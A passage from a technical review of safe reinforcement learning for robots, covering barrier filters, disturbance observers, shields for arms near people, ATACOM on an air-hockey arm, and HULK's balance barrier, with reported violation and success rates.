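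This approach is weakest at the start of training. With little data, an estimate that reflects the uncertainty has a wide range, so the filter blocks most of the actions the policy could learn from. If the range is too narrow, the filter lets the robot cross the safety boundary.

A *disturbance observer* estimates the error without learning a model of it. It predicts the next state with the existing model, compares the prediction with the measurement, and treats the difference as a disturbance. Suppose a robot should move 2.0 mm in 5 milliseconds at 0.4 m/s, but moves 2.5 mm. The observer estimates a disturbance of 0.1 m/s, and the filter subtracts that from the permitted speed. If the estimate is accurate to 5%, the remaining δ is 0.005 m/s. At a gain of 5, the robot can then cross the boundary by at most 1 mm, down from 2 cm.

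In *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2022) compared this with the Gaussian-process filter from the first barrier-filter experiments in 2019. They trained SAC policies for a simulated wheeled robot on slippery ground and for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. The table gives the violation rates for the quadrotor.

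| Training episodes | Disturbance observer | Gaussian process | Gaussian process, pre-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 15.8% | 91.4% | 30.8% |
| 501–1,000 | 2.6% | 79.6% | 22.8% |
| 1,001–1,500 | 0.2% | 59.8% | 20.0% |
| 1,501–2,000 | 0.0% | 40.4% | 7.8% |

For the wheeled robot, the observer's filter had no violations in 200 episodes, while the Gaussian process had a violation rate of 12% in the first 50. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gaussian processes, because the Illinois team believes the older method miscalculated its error range, making it too narrow.

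The quadrotor's early violations have a different cause. The observer's error stayed below 5% from the start, so bad estimates are unlikely to explain a violation rate of 15.8%. The team chose h without considering the rotors' thrust limit, and acknowledges that h may not be a valid barrier function under that limit. If no available thrust satisfies the barrier condition, knowing the disturbance exactly doesn't help.

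Since the observer did not improve much during training, the drop to zero violations probably came from the policy. It trained on the executed actions and may have learned to avoid states where the filter could not keep it safe. A policy can therefore learn to compensate for a faulty barrier as well as to exploit it. Which one it learns probably depends on the reward. The quadrotor's task was to follow a path, whereas in FAITH the reward increased as the object moved further past the edge, up to a point.

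An observer also depends on clean measurements. In the example above, a sensor error of 1 mm over 5 milliseconds looks like a disturbance of 0.2 m/s, twice the real one. Averaging over a longer time reduces the noise but delays the estimate. *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* (2024) combines an observer with a learned model of the remaining error.

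For legged robots, the model error may be too large for any useful margin to cover. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that models the robot's motion as nearly linear in a set of features and adds a margin for the remaining error. On a simulated quadrotor, the lowest value of h in an episode settled at about 0.24 to 0.36, which is safe. On Walker and HalfCheetah, two simulated running robots with a speed limit, the lowest value stayed at about −7.8 and −18.8 respectively and did not improve with training. The paper concludes that the model error was so large that the filter was effectively inactive.

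### Training against the worst push

The robust barrier from Princeton takes a different route and needs no formula for the robot or the error. Oh and colleagues treat safety as a game between a controller and a disturbance. If g(x) is the robot's present margin from failure, the safety value that their filter preserves is

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′) }

where x′ is the state that follows action u and disturbance d. The disturbance gets to respond to the action. The states where V is zero or more form the largest set in which the robot can stay safe under those disturbances.

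Nobody can solve this equation exactly for a four-legged robot, so the team trains one network to choose actions that raise the safety value and another, the disturbance network, to choose pushes that lower it. A disturbance network trained against only one controller may miss the weaknesses of others, so the team then trains another against controllers saved from several training runs. At each step, the filter uses this last network to predict the worst push for a candidate action, then checks how much of the safety value would remain.

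On a pendulum, where the largest possible safe set can be calculated exactly on a grid, the learned safe set covered nearly all of it. A barrier function derived by hand for the same motor limits covered visibly less. Robustness therefore need not shrink the safe set as much as a fixed margin would suggest.

This filter kept the simulated Go2 safe in all 50 runs, but the test conditions favoured it. The network that pushed the robot was the same one the filter used to predict pushes, and the forces stayed within the 50 newtons assumed in training. The theory guarantees safety only against disturbances similar to the predicted ones, and only if the network has found a local worst case. A stronger test would use a new adversary trained against the finished filter.

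The adversary could in principle include a heavier body or a slippery floor, if the designer expects them and puts them in the simulator. The Go2 experiment included only pushes to the torso. The experiment also leaves open whether a policy trained through the filter would find errors in the learned safety value.

### Randomizing the simulator

Designers usually prepare a policy for model error with *domain randomization*, varying quantities such as mass, friction and sensor noise from run to run so that the policy has to work across the whole range. In the CBF-RL navigation task with random velocity noise, for example, removing the filter lowered the success rate of the policy trained with both filter and penalty by only one percentage point.

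Randomization changes the policy but not the filter, so its effect depends on how training penalizes violations. Suppose the drift in the wall example varies between 0.1 m/s towards the wall and 0.1 m/s away from it. With a gain of 2, a policy that always pushes towards the wall ends up anywhere from 5 cm past the boundary to 5 cm short of it, and crosses in half the runs. If a crossing ends the run or reduces the reward, the policy can learn to keep a margin. If the reward covers only the task, as the Princeton group recommends for a perfect filter, the policy has no incentive to keep one.

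An intervention penalty uses the same model as the filter, so it does not solve this problem. It trains the policy to stay within the filter's limit even where that limit is wrong. After the designer removes the filter, the error remains in the network, and correcting it requires retraining the policy. With a filter still on the robot, the designer can at least lower the gain or widen the margin.

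### What changed after training

Most of these experiments tested the policy under the same kinds of error that it had met in training.

| Experiment | Errors in training | New at test or deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Object on a line | filter ignored the acceleration limit | nothing |
| Point robot among obstacles | random velocity noise | nothing |
| Quadrotor with disturbance observer | motor friction, air resistance, possibly an invalid barrier | nothing |
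| Four-legged robot under pushes | pushes of up to 50 N, for the filter only | nothing |
| Dodgeball humanoid | missing pixels, depth errors | real camera, tracker and robot |
| Humanoid near people | exact simulated scans | real scanner, delays and robot |
| Wheeled robot on a slope | unknown slope | different obstacles |

The last row comes from a second experiment by Emam and colleagues. They trained policies through the filter with one arrangement of obstacles and tested them on 200 others. The filter had the correct obstacles each time, but these policies completed only 17% of the tests. A policy trained with no obstacles and no filter completed 81%, presumably with the filter added for the test.

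The filter-trained policy had learned to avoid the places where obstacles used to be, because the critic had lowered its estimate of future reward each time the filter blocked the robot there. The team kept filtering the actions but calculated future reward as if the filter would not intervene again. This raised completion to 63%. In a similar drone task, it raised completion from 52% to 69%, compared with 87% for the policy trained without constraints. A policy that observed the obstacles, or had trained with many arrangements of them, would probably have lost less performance.

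Changing the robot itself is a different test because it makes the filter's model wrong as well. None of the CBF-RL, FAITH, PAC-MAN or Princeton experiments measures the effect of deliberately changing the robot's mass, friction or payload after training. Moving from simulation to hardware changes all of these slightly, by unknown amounts, but none of the hardware trials compares policies trained with and without a filter under the same change.

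Even a modest load could make the filter brake too late. A robot that moves at 1.0 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop. If it carries 20% more mass with the same braking force, it needs 0.30 m, so a filter that still assumes 0.25 m brakes 5 cm too late. A policy that has learned to always run up to the limit will cross the boundary every time, while one that slows down earlier by itself may be unaffected.

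A team could measure this by training policies with a filter, with a filter and a penalty, and with neither, then adding the load. Testing each policy with the old filter, a corrected filter and no filter would separate the policy's errors from the filter's. The most useful measurement would be how far each robot crosses the boundary as the load increases, since a success rate alone would not show whether a policy had any margin left.

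## What has been tested on robot arms

Most of the results above come from walking robots, drones and simulated vehicles. An arm bolted to a table can usually stop without falling, which gives a filter a simple fallback. But an arm often has to touch things, and a barrier on the distance to a button would keep the finger from ever pressing it, so the designer has to decide which contacts to forbid. Each link can also collide with something, and each possible collision adds a constraint. If more constraints apply at once than the arm has joints, there may be no motion that satisfies them all.

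*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes infeasible programs and deadlock near boundaries as a core problem of barrier filters. Relaxing the constraints avoids infeasibility but turns a hard limit into a penalty that someone has to tune. Deadlock can leave an arm's task unfinished, as it did for the arm that stalled with a bag of sweets.

### A shield that always keeps a way to stop

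*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) is an early example of training an arm through a safety filter. Thumm and Althoff simulated a six-joint arm on a workbench where a person, animated from motion-capture data, walked up and used a wrench. Their *shield* is a type of model predictive safety filter, which simulates ahead, rather than a barrier function, so it has no h and no gain.

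The policy chooses new target angles for the joints every 200 ms, and a planner turns them into an intended trajectory. The shield runs every 4 ms:

1. It takes the next short piece of the intended trajectory and adds a failsafe trajectory that brakes the arm to a full stop.
2. It calculates the space the arm would sweep through, and all the space the person could reach in the same time if no joint of their body moved faster than 2 m/s.
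3. If the two spaces never overlap, the arm executes the next piece.
4. Otherwise, the arm follows the last failsafe trajectory that passed this check.

If the measurements and the speed limit are correct, the arm never hits the person while moving, because it starts at rest and always has a verified way to stop. The person can still walk into the stopped arm.

The shield brakes harder than the planner does in normal motion, so the arm can work closer to people. From the top joint speed of 2 radians per second, the arm can stop in about 0.23 seconds under the failsafe limits, and a hand could move 0.45 m in that time. Under the planner's gentler limits, stopping would take over a second, and the hand could move more than 2 m.

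Thumm and Althoff trained SAC policies with and without the shield. With random goals, the unshielded arm had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes and the shielded arm had none. Both reached the goal in about 65% of episodes, although the unshielded policy learned slightly faster. With the shield, about 10% of episodes ended when the person walked into the stopped arm, and another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

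In a second task, the person always stood on the shortest path to the goal. The unshielded policy collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% later. Only the shielded policy learned to get around the person. A collision ended the episode, so the unshielded policy had few chances to explore beyond the person. A large collision penalty did not help the unshielded policy.

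This is good evidence that training through a filter can help an arm learn, at least in simulation. The team did not test the unshielded policy with the shield added afterwards. Adding it probably would not have made that policy succeed in the second task, because the shield can stop the arm but does not plan a detour.

### Fewer emergency stops

Frequent emergency braking is hard on the robot and unpleasant for people nearby. The shield only has to verify the next short piece of motion, so it may approve the start of a move and then interrupt it. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tried to reduce this braking by checking the whole move, followed by a stop, before the arm starts, and changing the action if the arm could come into contact with the person on the way.

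*Proactive replacement* picks another action at random:

1. It draws an action uniformly from everything the policy could have proposed.
2. It checks the whole move and the stop after it.
3. It repeats this until an action passes or it reaches a fixed number of attempts.
4. If no action passes, it uses a neutral action, such as staying in place.

*Proactive projection* keeps the new action close to the original:

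1. It enlarges the space the person could occupy by the radius of the arm's hand, so that it can treat the hand roughly as a point.
2. If the hand is already inside this enlarged space, it aims for the nearest point outside.
3. Otherwise, it draws a straight line from the hand to the end of the checked motion, and keeps the longest stretch from the hand that stays outside the enlarged space.
4. It plans a move that stops at the end of that stretch and checks it. If the move fails, it shortens the line and tries again, and eventually falls back on the neutral action.

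For example, if the motion would end 20 cm away and the enlarged space begins after 12 cm, projection moves the hand slightly less than 12 cm. The shield keeps running under both methods because neither is guaranteed to find an action that passes.

In a simulated reaching task next to a person, an ordinary shielded PPO policy triggered the failsafe on 2.5% of its steps, and on up to 7.5% early in training. Replacement and projection both cut the 2.5% rate to about 0.25%, or from ten interventions to about one in a full 400-step episode. The average reward, which is reported for this task instead of a success rate, did not fall with replacement and fell slightly with projection.

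The tenfold reduction applies only to failsafe braking. The published count excludes replaced and projected actions, which are also interventions. The policy may therefore have relied on the new layer as much as it had relied on the shield.

Thumm and colleagues preferred these methods to an intervention penalty because they found the penalty hard to tune. On a simulated point robot, deducting 0.01 for each use of the shield had no effect, while deducting 0.1 made the robot avoid the shield but perform its task worse. On the arm, they tried an algorithm that automatically adjusts the penalty to keep interventions below a limit, but it failed to learn a good policy even after extensive tuning.

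They blame the complexity of the task, but the policy's inputs may also have contributed. It received the distance to the person's head but not the direction, and nothing about the hands, which would make it hard to learn which way to dodge. The 2022 policy, which did learn a detour, received the positions of the head and both wrists relative to the robot's hand.

The team also ran the policies on a real six-joint Schunk arm. They report that the shielded policy consistently reached its target, and that both new methods moved the arm away from the person, with smoother motion and fewer failsafe interventions. They support these claims with a video but give no counts.

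### Learning on the constraint manifold

Another way to train an arm safely is to redefine its actions so that every action is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called ATACOM. For each constraint, ATACOM adds a *slack variable* equal to h, the room left before the limit. The safe combinations of state and slack form a surface, the *constraint manifold*. The policy's action sets a direction along this surface, so the robot stays on it if the model is right. Two further terms cancel any drift towards the limit and pull the robot back if it crosses the limit.

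The calculation is simple for a point robot moving straight towards a wall. If the action u lies between −1 and 1, the slack follows a linear rule and the surface's direction vectors have length 1, the executed velocity is

v = u · αh / √(1 + (αh)²)

Here α acts as the barrier gain, and the formula treats αh as a number without units. At 0.20 m from the wall with α = 2, the robot moves at 37% of the policy's commanded speed. The table compares this formula with a barrier filter. Speeds are in metres per second, and positive values are towards the wall.

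| Proposal | Barrier filter | ATACOM | ATACOM with directional constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.19 | −0.50 |

ATACOM maps different proposed actions to different executed actions, so it preserves the learning signal that a barrier filter removes. But it also changes safe actions, so it is not strictly a safety filter. The policy learns to compensate for ATACOM's scaling of its actions, and without that layer its proposals would be too fast near the wall, so the method fits the view that the safety mechanism should stay on the robot.

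The last column shows a correction from *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The original method slows the robot's retreat as much as its approach, which tends to hold it near the boundary and slows learning. The corrected version ignores a constraint whenever the action leads away from it. In simulations with 15 random seeds, a seven-joint KUKA arm learned air hockey faster and scored more often with this change. The faster motion sometimes caused small constraint violations, because the model left out the motor torques and the low-level controller.

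### Air hockey on a real arm

Air hockey is a good test for manipulation because the arm has to hit the puck without hitting the table. Liu and colleagues put no constraint on touching the puck and used 21 constraints for everything else, including the joint limits, the edges of the table and the heights of the hand, elbow and shoulder.

A policy trained in simulation scored on 87% of simulated shots but only 12% of shots on the real KUKA arm, because small errors in tracking and in the puck's motion spoiled its aim. Training then continued on the real arm for 3,000 episodes, which took about 24 hours, while another robot put the puck back after each shot. The policy's success rate rose to 71%, compared with 30% for a conventional planner, although the planner hit the puck harder. Each figure for the learned policy comes from 100 shots. The largest constraint violation in the evaluations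 stayed close to zero.

The simulator was not accurate enough for this task, and the safety layer let the policy learn from the real puck, including its drift on an uneven cushion of air. This is the clearest practical benefit of a safety layer during training in any of the arm experiments. The humanoid policies trained only in simulation. An earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022), used ATACOM on real manipulation tasks and near people, but with policies that had finished training in simulation.

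The team also tested the effect of errors in the layer's model. In simulation, they set the arm's assumed top speed to values from 50% to 150% of the true one and trained new policies. With the correct speed, constraint violations occurred in 0.1% of training episodes. Higher assumed speeds produced faster shots and more goals, but overestimating the speed generally led to more violations because the layer issued commands that the motors could not follow. The FAITH experiments with an object on a line showed the same pattern, so that finding, at least, seems to carry over to arms.

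Liu and colleagues compared ATACOM with a barrier filter only on a simulated quadrotor. ATACOM was safer and handled disturbances better, which they attribute to the barrier filter correcting an action only after a violation. But a barrier filter with a modest gain slows a robot well before it reaches the boundary, so the result may depend on how they tuned the filter.

### HULK: a balance barrier for heavy loads

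*HULK*, from a team at Amazon, applies the recipe of Yang and colleagues to a Unitree G1 that carries and pulls heavy objects. A load in the arms shifts the robot's centre of mass for as long as it holds the object, so the barrier protects balance. It is based on the *capture point*, the place on the ground where the robot would have to support itself to come to rest:

ξ = c + ċ/ω₀, with ω₀ = √(g/z)

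Here c is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, ċ its velocity, z its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. With the centre of mass at 0.7 m and moving forward at 0.5 m/s, the capture point is 13 cm ahead of it. The method shifts this point to account for the load, measures its distance d from the area the feet support or are about to support, and sets

h = 1 − d/d_max

so that h reaches zero when the point is d_max outside that area.

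During training, a filter makes the smallest change to the 15 lower-body joint targets that satisfies an approximate barrier condition. The change can be at most 30% of the distance between the joints' current positions and the proposed targets, even when a larger change is needed for safety. For a total proposed movement of 0.10 radians, the limit is 0.03. The reward includes the same kind of barrier term as CBF-RL, which penalizes interventions.

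The filter and its reward affect only one of two teacher policies, the one that learns to hold arm poses while forces pull on the wrists. The other learns to walk while holding large objects against the body. A student policy then learns to imitate both, and the robot runs the student without a filter. The paper states that neither the capped training filter nor the deployed policy has the control barrier function's guarantee.

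In simulation, the ablation compares the wrist-force teacher with and without the barrier. Both versions also learned from a predictive model of the loaded robot.

| Measure | Without barrier | With barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed error, 10 kg per arm | 0.242 m/s | 0.210 m/s |
| Sideways speed error, 10 kg per arm | 0.257 m/s | 0.142 m/s |
| Worst balance margin after a push | −0.251 m | −0.162 m |
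| Largest push survived in every direction | 110 N | 130 N |
| Arm error, 40 N at each wrist | 0.162 rad | 0.176 rad |
| Combined walking error, 20 N at each wrist | 0.543 | 0.752 |
| Combined walking error, 40 N at each wrist | 0.839 | 0.948 |

The barrier improved balance and helped the robot walk with a load, but the robot followed its walking commands less accurately when forces pulled on its wrists. The difference in arm error was small and well within the measured spread. The team suggests that a robot carrying something may do better if it allows errors in its motion to keep its balance.

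The five evaluation seeds changed only the test conditions, so the table compares one trained policy with another. The team also added the filter and the reward at the same time, so the results do not show which of them helped.

On the real G1, the student completed 5 of 6 trials pushing or pulling a 150 kg cart, and all four trials with each of three carried loads. The best competing controller completed 3 of 6 with the cart and none with a canister held at the robot's side. The competing controllers differed from HULK in much more than the barrier, and the team did not test a student trained without it. The barrier does not limit where the arms go or how hard they press. HULK is therefore evidence that a training-time barrier can help a robot stay upright while it manipulates something, but it offers little evidence on whether one can keep an arm from hitting things.

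### Fine-tuning large manipulation models

Runtime filters for vision-language-action models leave the network unchanged. Two methods from autumn 2026 train these models to be safer, but neither trains them through a barrier filter.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) fine-tunes the model using a safety critic. The critic learns from camera images, with safety scores from a vision-language model instead of human labels. Training maximizes the task reward where the critic judges the robot safe, and teaches recovery near unsafe states. On five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, the method cut the total safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 over SafeVLA. The critic guides how the policy learns rather than correcting the robot's actions as a filter would.

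*VLA-Stem* (2026) instead leaves the large model unchanged and uses reinforcement learning to train a small policy that runs after it. The small policy follows the path set by the model's actions but can change the movement and timing to avoid obstacles. In six simulated settings, the robot completed 52.8% of tasks without a collision, compared with 23.7% for the strongest safety baseline. This could suit someone who cannot retrain a large model but wants more than the smallest immediate correction. Because the small policy is also a learned network, it does not provide a barrier filter's guarantee.

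### Missing comparisons

None of these studies trains an arm policy through a control barrier function filter and then compares its performance with the filter on and off. It is therefore unknown how heavily an arm policy would depend on such a filter, or whether an intervention penalty would prevent that dependence. *HULK* comes closest, but its barrier applies to the legs and it reports no tests with the filter on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same learned barrier filter in training and deployment, but its running example is a touchdown game.

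The arm studies also don't compare training through a filter with adding the same filter after training. They don't compare a barrier filter with ATACOM on an arm or measure chattering in the joints either. The filters and layers limit position, separation or balance, but not contact force. The experiments therefore offer little guidance for tasks where the arm has to press on something, such as polishing or inserting a plug.

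Thumm and Althoff trained one policy with a shield and one without, using the same arm, person and goals. Testing each policy with the shield on and off would take four sets of simulated runs and no new training. Repeating the training with a barrier filter would then show whether the results depend on the type of filter.
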